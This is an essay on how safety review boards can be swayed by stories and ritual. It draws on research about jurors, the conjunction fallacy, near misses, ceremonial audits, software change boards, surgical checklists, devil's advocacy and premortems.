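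The psychologists Pennington and Hastie had already found that jurors who reached different verdicts told different stories. Jurors were also more likely to "recognise" sentences that fitted their verdict, including some that nobody had said at the trial. But the jurors might have picked a verdict first and then made up a story to justify it. To rule this out, Pennington and Hastie ran an experiment that changed how easy each story was to build but kept the evidence the same.

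They played 130 students a taped summary of a real murder trial in which the defendant claimed self-defence. The summary had 50 sentences for the prosecution and 50 for the defence. Each side's sentences followed either the order of events (story order) or the order in which witnesses described them (witness order). The table shows the share of students who chose "guilty".

| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
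| --- | --- | --- |
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

The content was the same in all four versions, yet the conviction rate ranged from 31% to 78%. Each group had only about 32 students, so the percentages are rough, but chance is very unlikely to produce a 47-point gap.

In *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, Hastie and Pennington write that jurors are confident in a story when it explains the credible evidence, has no missing parts, doesn't contradict itself, resembles events they already know about, and has no plausible rival. A false story can meet most of these conditions. Jurors also give too little weight to how reliable the sources are and how strong each inference is.

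Review boards should worry most about the lack of a rival story, because often only the project team presents a full account. But Hastie (2008), in *What's the story?*, cites an experiment in which mock jurors convicted more often after hearing a weak defence story than after hearing none. If boards react the same way, an engineer with only a sketchy idea of how a part might fail could do better to point out flaws in the team's account than to offer another.

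People also fill gaps in a story. The Geophysical Institute in Alaska describes a study in which psychologists showed volunteers a filmed murder trial and asked them to explain their verdicts. Of the events the volunteers mentioned, 45% had not come up in the testimony and came instead from their experience and their assumptions about people. Similarly, nobody had seen Columbia's damaged wing, and managers filled that gap with the kind of damage they knew from earlier flights.

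People reason this way to different degrees. *How Well Do Jurors Reason?* describes a range, from jurors who build a single story, pass over whatever doesn't fit, and end up very certain, to jurors who compare several accounts with the evidence and with each other. The most confident person in a meeting may therefore be the one who has considered the fewest alternatives.

### More detail, less probability

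Adding detail to a story often makes it more convincing, although it can only make the whole story less likely. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment about an imaginary woman called Linda, who was bright, outspoken and concerned about social justice. They asked 142 students whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second answer has to be wrong, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it. This mistake is the conjunction fallacy. For any two claims $A$ and $B$,

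$$P(A\text{ and }B)=P(A)\times P(B\mid A)\le P(A)$$

Professional forecasters made the same kind of mistake. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would break off relations. The second group's typical estimate was 0.47%, more than three times the first group's 0.14%. The invasion gave those forecasters a reason for the break, so they found the break easier to believe.

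A safety argument can have the same appeal. Suppose a team explains in five steps why a damaged part will hold, and each step has a 90% chance of being right if the earlier ones are. The chance that the whole explanation is right is

$$0.9^5\approx 59\%$$

The 59% figure is the chance that the team is right about why the part will hold. The chance that the part is safe could be higher, because it might hold for some other reason. But someone who hears five plausible steps, each leading naturally to the next, is likely to feel about as sure of the whole explanation as of any one step.

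A system with ten independent ways to fail, each with a 2% chance, has about an 18% chance of at least one failure. Any single account of how it might fail will still sound far-fetched, so a board that considers them one at a time could dismiss all ten.

Some of the conjunction fallacy comes from the wording of the questions. Participants may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, 65% of people made the mistake when they answered in percentages, but 25% did when they said how many of 100 people fitted each description. The forecasters' answers are harder to explain this way, because neither group saw the other group's question.

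### Lost in a story

Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, studied what happens when people become absorbed in a story. They call this absorption "transportation" and describe it as a mixture of attention, mental images and feelings. They theorise that absorbed readers are less willing or less able to argue with what they are reading.

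Students in one study read a nine-page true story about a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. They then rated how absorbed they had been, on items such as whether they could picture the events and whether their minds had wandered. In the first experiment, with 97 students, the more absorbed half thought stabbings were more common than the rest did. They also leaned further towards restricting psychiatric patients' freedom, scoring 96 out of 120 against 87. Both differences were small, and the one about patients could plausibly be due to chance. Half the students had been told that the story was fiction and half that it was a newspaper report, but this made almost no difference to their beliefs.

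In the second experiment, 69 students had to go back through the story and circle anything that seemed false. The more absorbed readers circled about four passages on average, and the others about eleven. Both groups remembered the facts equally well, so careless reading does not explain the difference.

This result doesn't show whether absorption changed students' beliefs, because those who found the story unconvincing might have been less absorbed for that reason. Green and Brock partly addressed this in a later experiment with 258 students by using instructions to make some readers less absorbed. Those readers' beliefs also moved less towards the story.

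Transportation is probably the least important of these mechanisms in an ordinary review, because few engineers become absorbed in a slide about a valve. It might matter more when somebody describes a dramatic repair that saved an earlier mission.

### What people remember the next day

*Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann, 2024) compared how long statistics and stories affect people's beliefs. Each participant saw a statistic about how many reviews of one imaginary product were positive, read about one reviewer's experience of another, and got no information about a third. They estimated how likely another review of each product was to be positive, immediately and again a day later.

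Statistics moved people's beliefs more than stories did at first, but within a day the effect of a statistic had shrunk by 73%, compared with 32% for a story. At those rates, a statistic would need more than two and a half times the initial effect of a story to stay ahead the next day.

The main reason seems to be that people couldn't recall the statistics. According to a summary of *Stories, statistics, and memory* (2024), participants recalled stories more accurately, and further experiments traced this to the stories' descriptive content. A board that can see a table of test results doesn't depend on memory in this way, but the danger is greater when it decides after a series of briefings. At NASA, for example, the first review can come weeks before the last. By the last one, an official may remember why the engineers were confident but not how many tests they had run.

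People may not notice the effect on themselves. Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) found that people were more confident in beliefs formed after false stories than after false numbers, even though the stories took them further from the rational answer. The effect also appeared among people who said the story had not influenced them.

### When luck looks like success

Organisations also tell stories about their own near misses, events that could have ended in disaster but didn't, partly because of luck. People could describe a near miss afterwards as a warning, but they tend to describe it as proof that the system works. AIHA, an American association of workplace health specialists, calls the research on this "unequivocal".

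Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of an imaginary space mission. The manager made the same decisions each time, but the mission succeeded, failed, or survived only by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one and well above the one whose mission failed. This evidence comes closest to a real review because some of the raters worked on spacecraft.

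Dillon and Tinsley then asked people to choose between a safer and a riskier course for a Mars rover. Everyone saw data on past failures, and some also read about near misses. Those who had read about near misses were more likely to take the risk. They felt safer, though they did not necessarily think failure was less likely. If managers react the same way, a board could record the correct probability of failure and still not take it seriously enough.

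A flight that lands safely is some evidence that the design is sound, so it isn't always a mistake to find a safe outcome reassuring. But people may count the landing and ignore what happened during the flight.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a design is flawed. If it is sound, 5% of flights come back with some damage, but the damage is never fatal. If it is flawed, half of all flights suffer damage, and one in five of those ends in disaster, so 40% of flights come back damaged but safe. The spacecraft then flies once and lands safely with damage. Someone who counts only the landing should lower the chance of a flaw from 10% to 9%. Someone who also counts the damage should raise it to

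$$\frac{0.10\times 0.40}{0.10\times 0.40+0.90\times 0.05}\approx 47\%$$

The same flight can be alarming or slightly reassuring, depending on how people describe it. Before the Challenger disaster, NASA's managers mostly chose the reassuring description for flights with eroded O-rings.

How people describe a near miss also affects what they do next. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) examined decisions about hazards such as hurricanes. People took fewer precautions when they saw a near miss as a disaster that had not happened, and more when they saw it as a disaster that had almost happened.

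### When numbers win

Stories are not reliably more persuasive than statistics. Mike Allen and Raymond Preiss combined the early experiments in 1997 and found that statistical evidence was slightly more persuasive than narrative evidence. In 2015 Simon Zebregs and colleagues found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while narratives had more influence on what people intended to do. Traci Freling and colleagues combined 61 studies in 2020 and found that anecdotes were more persuasive when the subject was emotionally engaging, such as a serious threat to a person's own health, and that statistics were more persuasive otherwise.

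These results fit Graeber and colleagues' finding that statistics have the larger effect at first. They also suggest that statistical evidence may be more persuasive in a routine review, where people discuss numbers without much emotion, than in one where a crew's lives are at stake and the launch date is close.

Most of the participants in these studies were students or members of the public, and engineers might do better. Hastie and Pennington watched four trial judges work through two of their cases. The judges also built stories, but spent much more time than jurors on the credibility of witnesses and the strength of inferences. Four judges are too few to show much, though training probably makes some difference.

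Expertise does not fully protect people, however. Physicians are another example, besides the forecasters and the NASA staff. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* cites a study in which physicians' diagnoses depended on whether they saw the laboratory results or the physical examination first, and treats it as one of many examples of judgments that change with the order of the information. Knowledge may even make a story more absorbing. In *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, an experiment with 152 students, readers who already knew something about the story's themes became more absorbed in it.

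A bigger objection to blaming stories is that people often need them to understand data. *Diverging Decisions?* cites a study in which mock jurors' decisions matched the evidence better when they heard it as a chronological narrative than when they heard it divided up by lawyers' questions of law. Pennington and Hastie's experiment is compatible with this, because it shows that a clear story can give one side an unfair advantage, but not that a jury would decide better if both sides were confusing.

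On the night before Challenger's launch, Boisjoly described what cold would do to the seals. His story deserved more weight because it gave people a reason to compare cold flights with warm ones. The managers who demanded numbers instead were not obviously more scientific.

### Stories that could fail

Boards therefore need a way to tell a useful story from a merely satisfying one. In 2008 a Wisconsin jury convicted Mark Jensen of murdering his wife, Julie. *Narrative, Truth, and Trial* (Griffin, 2013) describes a letter she had left with a neighbour, naming her husband as the first suspect if anything happened to her. The prosecution said she had written it in fear of her life, while the defence said she was planning to kill herself and frame him. Jurors called the letter the most important piece of evidence, but it arguably fitted both stories, so on its own it did little to show which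 was true. The verdict may still have been right. The courts later ordered a new trial, and in 2023 a second jury convicted Jensen without hearing the letter.

A fact supports a story only if it would be less surprising if the story were true than if it were false. People don't naturally make this comparison. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Fischhoff gave students everyday events, each with two possible causes. In one, a person stole office supplies because they were either poor or unreliable. Some students chose the better explanation, while others answered related questions about the same pairs. The explanations chosen most closely matched the answers about which cause was more likely to have been present, given the theft. Fischhoff argues that people should instead ask how likely the cause was to lead to the theft.

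Knowing that its engineers are excellent doesn't help a board predict much about the next flight. "We have excellent engineers" sounds like a good explanation for a run of safe flights, and it is probably true, but NASA also had excellent engineers when it lost two shuttles. An explanation based on how a seal works can be more useful if the board can use it to predict how much damage to expect.

Suppose a board thinks there is a 50% chance that a team is right about why a seal is safe. The team names a limit for the damage in the next test. The damage has a 95% chance of staying within that limit if the team is right, and a 40% chance if the team is wrong.

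| Result of the test | Chance that the team is right, if it set a limit | Chance if it would accept any result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Damage within the limit | 70% | 50% |
| Damage beyond the limit | 8% | 50% |

The team that set a limit has a testable story, and the test can add to the team's credibility because a result beyond the limit would have reduced it. The other team has an all-absorbing story, which can explain any result, so the board learns nothing from hearing that the result fits. That story may still be true, but the board can't use test results to find out.

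A failed prediction doesn't always mean a team should abandon its whole explanation. The test equipment may have been faulty, or one step in the explanation may need correcting. But the corrected explanation should still rule out some test results. A team that blames a faulty sensor, for example, should expect the test to pass when it is repeated with a working sensor, and should give up that excuse if the repeat fails.

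The wording of a story often doesn't show whether it can be tested. "The damage is within our experience" is a testable claim if the limits of that experience are set before the flight, but not if every safe landing extends them.

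## Why do reviews continue after they stop affecting decisions?

A ritual review can go on for years even though it takes up senior people's time and catches nothing. Sociologists who study organisations point to two benefits that don't require the review to change a decision. It lets the organisation show regulators, customers and courts that it is careful, and it protects managers from blame if something goes wrong.

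### Looking responsible

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argued that organisations adopt many of their departments and procedures because outsiders expect them. The paper called these expectations "myths", meaning that people take them for granted without checking whether meeting them improves the work. An organisation that meets them gains legitimacy, which brings it money and a better chance of survival. Accepted procedures also help it avoid claims of negligence. A rocket company that held no readiness reviews would struggle to find customers, even if its rockets were safe.

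General rules often fit the work badly, but an organisation that drops them loses legitimacy. Meyer and Rowan thought organisations usually get round this by "decoupling", or keeping the formal structure while employees do the work in whatever way seems practical. Managers avoid looking too closely, because an inspection would reveal the gap between the rules and the work. They still hold inspections because outsiders expect them, but the inspections become ceremonial, and staff and outsiders trust each other to be doing their jobs. Meyer and Rowan did not regard this as fraud, and thought it might even be the most reasonable way to get good work out of people whose rules don't suit their task.

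Ceremony is probably more common where results are hard to judge. A customer can inspect a car, for example, but it is much harder to show that a school has taught its graduates badly. Safety is also hard to judge, because an organisation with lax reviews can go for years without an accident.

The theory is better at explaining why organisations keep reviews than why some reviews stop affecting decisions. Meyer and Rowan offered propositions and examples but did not test the propositions. NASA had as much need to look responsible in 2009 as in 1986, but in 2009 its managers kept Discovery on the ground until engineers understood the broken valve.

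Individual managers have their own reasons to keep a review. In 1981 Martha Feldman and James March noted that people in organisations collect information they never use, and ask for more while ignoring what they have. Eight to Late (2012), a blog that discusses their paper, explains that people come to judge a decision-maker's competence by the volume of information collected. A manager whose decision turns out badly can expect to be asked why they didn't find out more, but people rarely get into trouble for finding out too much. A thick file therefore protects whoever signs it, even if they haven't read it. But a thick file can still omit a problem, as Challenger's readiness papers did with the O-ring trouble.

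### Audits and plans that reassure

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, described a similar process in *The Audit Society* in 1997. Auditors can seldom examine all of an organisation's work, so they check whether it has a system for controlling that work. The organisation responds by producing records that auditors can check, but these may reveal little about the work. When an audit misses a scandal, people tend to demand more auditing instead of asking whether an audit could have found the problem.

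Safety audits can lead to corrective actions that do little to reduce the hazard. TapRooT's *Do your audits identify critical safety issues?* mentions research on 327 corrective actions that followed audits. Only about 16% were strongly connected to the hazard the auditor had asked about. This figure is second-hand and comes from a company that sells investigation methods, so it is only a rough indication.

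In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke used the term "fantasy documents" for plans to deal with disasters that nobody knew how to handle. One of his examples is the oil industry's plan for cleaning up a 200,000-barrel spill in Prince William Sound, Alaska, although nobody had ever contained a spill that size in open water. When the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground there in 1989 and spilled somewhat more than that, the barge meant to carry the clean-up equipment was out of service. The plan allowed five hours for the equipment to arrive, but it took about 14.

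Clarke argued that some emergency plans let organisations claim they have a danger under control, which makes it easier to get permission to carry on. Even an unworkable plan can do this, since years may pass before anyone has to use it. His cases are extreme, and many emergency plans work because people practise them. A board can ask when someone last tested a plan and what went wrong.

### Confidence without new information

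An empty review can still reassure the people who rely on it. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, use the term "probative blindness" for safety activities that provide assurance even where it is unwarranted. People become more confident without learning anything new about the danger. Rae and Alexander found this in accidents, with hindsight, and in everyday safety work.

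The imaginary boards in the first section show the harm this can do. A manager who mistakes the lax board for the strict one will expect about 13 unsafe launches per thousand approvals but get about 48. The manager may also decide that the board's check is enough and cancel a test that would have caught some of them, in which case the organisation would have been safer without the board.

Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, ask why organisations do so much safety work, which is everything people do mainly to manage safety. They distinguish it from the safety of work, which is the prevention of injury. Prevention is very hard to measure, so organisations present evidence of safety work instead. For example, a company can easily prove that it held 40 review meetings, but not that the meetings prevented an accident.

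According to *Smoke screen safety*, a blog post critical of their approach, Rae and Provan divide safety work into four kinds:

- **Social:** affirming that the organisation values safety and achieves it.
- **Demonstrated:** proving safety to outsiders.
- **Administrative:** setting rules and following them.
- **Physical:** changing the workplace itself.

A launch review can do the first three without anyone changing the rocket. The blog's author objects that all four miss the point, which is to help people deal with risk. That seems too harsh, because physical changes often help most, but the objection does apply to a review that does only the first three.

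Rae and Provan argue that a company can still need safety work that fails to prevent injuries, because without it the company could not convince others that it was doing enough, and might have to stop its main business. An empty review is therefore hard to abolish, since even managers who know it is empty have a good reason to keep it. Those managers could still admit to themselves what the review is for, and make sure that the real checking happens somewhere else.

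### Easy to add, hard to remove

Some safety work does not even reassure anyone. Researchers call this "safety clutter", meaning procedures, documents and meetings done in the name of safety that don't make the work safer. Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues studied it in construction for their 2026 paper *Safety clutter*. They held three focus groups with safety practitioners, and one researcher spent about 200 hours shadowing crews at 11 building sites.

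Much of the clutter the researchers found came from activities that were useful in principle. A supervisor described one crew hearing about the danger of heat in three meetings for the same task on the same day. Other requirements were useless in themselves. AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026), an article by an Australian safety institute, gives the example of judging the risk of serious injuries by the overall injury rate, even though that rate does not reliably indicate it. The article also quotes a safety coordinator on a policy that was still in place but "does not match what we actually do now".

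Unnecessary safety requirements build up because adding a requirement is much easier than removing one. An accident creates pressure to do something, and managers often respond with a rule for everybody, including people whose work doesn't involve the danger. No similar pressure prompts them to remove a rule. A superintendent told Raheemy and colleagues, "They just add stuff without actually seeing if it works".

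A simple model shows how much removal matters. If a team adds $a$ questions to a checklist each year and removes a fraction $r$ of the existing ones, the list will grow or shrink towards a length of

$$L=\frac{a}{r}$$

If two teams each add 12 questions a year to their review lists, the team that removes 5% of its list annually will end up with 240 questions, and the team that removes 25% will end up with 48.

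The construction study is limited by its reliance on practitioners' judgement of what was useful, and the researchers say that nobody has yet firmly shown that clutter causes serious injuries. Workers may dismiss a good precaution because they never see the rare accident it prevents. An electrician told the researchers that he didn't believe any of his paperwork kept people safe. He may be right about most of it, but somebody should find out why each form exists before throwing it away.

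### Boards that approve software changes

Many companies have a change advisory board, a group of managers and specialists from outside the development team who approve changes to important software. In 2021 Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), published a review of how financial firms handled such changes. According to the law firm HSF Kramer's summary, *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021), the boards had approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed in 2019, and at some firms the board had rejected none. Major changes were also twice as likely as standard ones to cause an incident.

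Most firms had told the FCA they were confident they could assess risks. The law firm Osborne Clarke notes that these answers probably reflected response bias, since the FCA's other findings did not support them. Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* reports that the regulator also suggested, more charitably, that the boards might work more like flight control, scheduling changes so that they don't collide, than like a check on whether each change is safe.

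As the first section explained, a 90% approval rate is weak evidence that a review has stopped affecting decisions. A year without a rejection is stronger evidence if the board saw many changes. If a working board would reject 2% of changes, its chance of rejecting none would be about 36% over 50 changes, but under 2% over 200. Even then, the review might still have affected decisions, because the board might have delayed some changes or sent them back for more work, or teams might have withdrawn their weakest proposals beforehand.

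Google's DORA research programme surveys people who work with software. Its *Streamlining change approval* reports that approval by an outside board or a senior manager was associated with worse software delivery. It found no evidence that more formal outside review was associated with a lower change fail rate, the share of changes that cause problems in use. *Accelerate* (2018), quoted in sysdesign-wiki's *External approval ineffectiveness*, reports that companies with outside approval released software less often and took longer to put changes into use and recover from failures.

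DORA attributes this to the size of each release. When approval is slow, teams save up changes and release them together, and a large release is harder to get right. The company may then respond to failures by requiring more approvals, which slow the teams down further. DORA recommends that colleagues review each change as it is written, with automated tests to catch faults early, and that boards concentrate on coordination and business trade-offs.

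These are correlations, and the causation could be reversed, since companies that have had serious outages, or whose software is old and fragile, have more reason to set up a board. A fail rate measures only how often changes go wrong, but a bank may mainly want its board to prevent one disastrous failure. Respondents were describing their own companies, and Google sells tools for the kind of development that DORA recommends.

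Fail rates are also hard to compare because companies with boards tend to make larger releases. If each small change has a 1% chance of causing a failure, a release that combines 20 of them has an 18% chance. So companies with boards should have higher fail rates if the boards catch nothing. If their rates are no higher, the boards may be catching some bad changes but losing the benefit through delay. The surveys are therefore better evidence that outside approval isn't worth the delay for ordinary software than that boards catch nothing.

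Findings about software reviews are of little use for judging the review before a rocket launch. A software company can release a change to a few users, watch what happens and withdraw it within minutes. A rocket launch is irreversible, so quick feedback can't replace the review.

### Keeping a checklist alive

Google's launch engineers described trying to keep their checklist from growing out of control. They required a reason for every question and, at one point, a vice president's approval for any addition. Once or twice a year, somebody reviewed the whole list for obsolete items. In the model above, the first rule reduces $a$ and the review raises $r$.

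The engineers also shortened the list by pointing teams to shared systems. Several pages about how to protect a service from too many requests could become one line telling the team to use a system that already did this. Keeping the list short mattered because busy developers tend to sidestep a process they find too burdensome. Even so, the engineers admit that by 2009 the difficulty of launching a small new service at Google had become legendary.

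Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), uses operational readiness reviews. According to its published guidance, each team completes a checklist before releasing a service to customers. The checklist covers topics such as the service's design, its release process and how staff will handle failures, and many of the questions come from the company's written analyses of earlier incidents. Teams repeat the review periodically to check whether the service has drifted from good practice, and AWS suggests replacing some questions with automatic checks.

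Tying each question to a real failure makes it easier to explain why the question is there, but it doesn't prevent clutter. The blanket rules on building sites also came from real accidents. A list built from past incidents may also miss a new kind of failure. Amazon's teams review themselves, so a team under pressure can judge itself leniently, as project managers often do in their status reports. Repeating the review is probably the most useful part of the design, because a one-off approval doesn't cover what happens to the service afterwards.

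Medicine has better data than these two accounts, which come from the companies themselves and don't compare reviewed launches with similar unreviewed ones.

### What happened to the surgical checklist

In 2009 Alex Haynes, Atul Gawande and colleagues reported on a 19-item surgical checklist they had helped the World Health Organization develop. The surgical team goes through it aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room. They confirm things like the patient's identity, the site of the operation and whether the patient has had antibiotics. The researchers compared results at eight hospitals in eight countries before and after the hospitals introduced the checklist.

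Ontario later told its hospitals to report publicly on their use of a surgical checklist, and nearly all of them adopted one. In 2014 David Urbach and colleagues compared, at 101 hospitals, the three months before the checklist was introduced with the three months after.

| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operations before | 3,733 | 109,341 |
| Operations after | 3,955 | 106,370 |
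| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |

The death rate almost halved in the first study, but neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. Ontario's data are compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, so they allow for a modest benefit but not a halving.

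In an editorial published with the Ontario study, the surgeon Lucian Leape thought the most likely explanation for its result was that many teams hadn't really used the checklist. Hospitals reported using it in nearly every operation, but a team can easily tick the boxes without stopping to talk. Stephanie Russ and colleagues reported in 2015 that teams observed in English hospitals covered about two-thirds of the items on average. In over 40% of cases somebody was missing from the team, and in over 70% people failed to pause or concentrate.

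The other possibility is that the first study exaggerated the benefit. It had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from other changes, or from staff taking more care because researchers were watching. Staff carried out all six basic safety steps for 34% of patients before the checklist and 57% after, which seems a small change for such a large fall in deaths. The fall was steepest in the poorer hospitals, where there was more room for improvement. In the four richer ones, the death rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could be due to chance.

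Later studies suggest that both explanations are partly right. In Norway, Arvid Haugen and colleagues introduced the checklist to surgical departments in random order and reported in 2015 that complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, though deaths did not fall significantly overall. In South Carolina, 14 hospitals completed a voluntary programme that helped them put the checklist into practice. Their death rate after surgery fell from 3.38% to 2.84% over three years, while the rate at the state's other hospitals rose from 3.50% to 3.71%. Hospitals that finish a voluntary programme are probably already better run, so the checklist probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

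The checklist probably does help teams that use it to talk to each other, though less than the first study suggested. Ontario's government got almost all hospitals to adopt it and report near-perfect compliance, but without most of the expected benefit.

### Signs of decay

An outsider can look for signs that a review is ceasing to affect decisions. Each sign may also have an innocent explanation, so the table includes a way to check.

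| Sign | Innocent explanation | What to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The board has not refused, delayed or changed anything for a long time | Smaller reviews fixed the problems earlier | What those reviews changed |
| Managers announce the date before the review | Customers and suppliers need a date to plan around | Whether a review has ever moved a date |
| Reported compliance is close to 100% | People really do follow the procedure | What an observer sees on an ordinary day |
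| Nobody can explain why a question is on the list | People have forgotten a hazard that still exists | The incident or analysis that led to the question |
| Follow-up actions mostly change documents | The documents were the problem | How each action reduces the hazard |
| The board keeps closing the same anomaly with the same phrase | Engineers understand the anomaly well | Which result would have kept it open |
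| The summary is more reassuring than the analysis | Senior managers need something short | Whether the main caveats are still there |

The last two signs appeared before both shuttle accidents. But investigators looked for these signs afterwards, and nobody has counted how often they appear at organisations whose reviews work well, so a single sign is weak evidence.

Managers can also fake some of these signs once they know outsiders are looking for them. A board that wants to look strict can reject a few unimportant proposals every year. A good result is harder to fake when someone secretly plants errors in the material and counts how many the reviewers find.

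## Which meeting formats resist persuasion when tested?

A meeting format helps a safety review if it makes the board less likely to approve unsafe proposals without making it just as reluctant to approve safe ones. Researchers can rarely test this directly because they seldom know which proposals were unsafe, so they usually measure something easier, such as how confident people feel about a plan, how many problems they think of, or how experts rate their recommendations. Many participants in these studies were students, and most of the decisions were about business strategy, hiring or science.

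### Giving somebody the job of disagreeing

In devil's advocacy, one person or subgroup attacks a proposed plan and its assumptions, without having to offer an alternative. The team then revises the plan to meet the criticism. In dialectical inquiry, the opponents also build a rival plan on opposite assumptions. The two sides debate, agree which assumptions survived, and base the decision on those.

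In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy with ordinary consensus-seeking, in groups of MBA students working on a business case. Judges rated the recommendations and assumptions of groups that used either method above those of the consensus groups. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, repeated the comparison with fast-rising middle managers, and the consensus groups again did worse. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, offer an explanation. Groups that used either method produced better recommendations than their average member did, while consensus groups did not clearly improve on theirs.

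Other research mostly agrees. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk's 1990 summary of the experiments found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that both methods had improved on having a group work from expert advice that nobody opposes.

It is less clear whether dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy is better. The 1986 groups produced better assumptions with dialectical inquiry. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, found the reverse in 25 groups, although devil's advocacy took longer. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), which used a business game with students and experienced managers, favoured dialectical inquiry. In a safety review, dialectical inquiry carries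 an extra risk because a weak rival story can be worse than none, as it was for the mock jurors in the experiment Hastie cites.

Arguing also reduces goodwill. Members of the 1986 consensus groups were happier with their groups and accepted the decisions more readily, though in the business game dialectical inquiry satisfied people most. In De Dreu and Weingart's analysis, teams that disagreed more about their work tended to perform worse. More conflict is clearly not always better, though it may not have caused the poor performance, since struggling teams probably have more to disagree about.

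The main weakness of these experiments is how they measured quality. A business case has no correct answer, so judges may have rewarded recommendations that looked thorough but would have failed in practice.

### Critics who mean it

Devil's advocates are playing a part, and usually everyone in the room knows it. In an experiment published in 2001 by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues, a group member who really disagreed stimulated more and better solutions than someone assigned to play devil's advocate. This was true whether the group didn't know what the advocate really thought, knew that the advocate privately disagreed with the assigned argument, or knew that the advocate believed it. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, a devil's advocate had mainly led people to think of more support for the view they already held.

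Surprisingly, even an advocate known to believe the argument did worse. Perhaps people discount an objection more easily when raising it is somebody's job. In Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018), Nemeth complains that people want a technique that will "clone the stimulating effects of dissent" without the conflict and dislike that dissent brings.

These results are compatible with Schweiger's, because an appointed critic may be better than no critic and still worse than a sincere one. But Nemeth's laboratory experiments measured people's thoughts and solutions, so they are only indirect evidence about launch decisions.

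A board can't order its members to disagree sincerely, but it can find out who already does and make sure they attend. This takes little effort, though it causes some discomfort. Sincere dissenters may still have little effect. Boisjoly and his colleagues sincerely objected the night before Challenger's launch, and their managers overruled them in private. A sincere dissenter probably helps most when the decision-maker has to answer the objection on the record, as NASA's administrator did in 2006.

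### Imagining that the project has failed

The psychologist Gary Klein devised the premortem to draw out criticism without singling out a critic. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes the procedure. Once the team knows the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down every reason they can think of for the failure. They then take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until the list is complete. Afterwards, the manager looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

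In one of Klein's examples, a team was preparing software for military planners. A member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out in the premortem that the software would take hours to run on some of the laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

Klein also cites a 1989 study of "prospective hindsight" by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, writing that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Collins points out in *The premortem* that the study did not find this. People who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen, but the researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good.

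The finding is still useful because it suggests a way to use people's taste for stories to challenge the project's own story. People find it easier to explain something that has happened than something that might, and in a premortem they explain an imagined disaster as if it had already happened.

Later experiments tested the premortem itself. In 2010, Beth Veinott, Klein and a colleague asked 178 students to evaluate a plan for a lockdown during a flu epidemic, using one of five procedures. According to Collins, the premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. When the students then came up with solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group. In *Premortem* (2020), Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott also found that confidence fell among 53 students assessing a university's response to a security breach. In a second experiment, with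 43 students, they found no clear difference between groups and individuals.

Lowering confidence in a plan is an improvement only if people were too confident in it. Each of these experiments used a single plan, so they can't show whether a premortem lowers confidence more for bad plans than for good ones. If it made people equally doubtful about every plan, it would be no better at filtering out unsafe ones than the board in the first section that rejected proposals at random. The recovery in confidence is also worrying, because thinking of a solution doesn't show that it works.

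Gallop's *How to Catch a Black Swan* reports the most relevant experiment, a comparison of the premortem with brainstorming. In teams of four to six, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo and to recommend changes. Senior faculty members then scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used. The premortem teams identified more risks that were both creative and plausible, and suggested better changes. They were also better at spotting the unexpected problems that had occurred in the real project on which the scenario was based. However, only about ten teams used each technique, and identifying a risk on paper is easier than stopping a project because of it.

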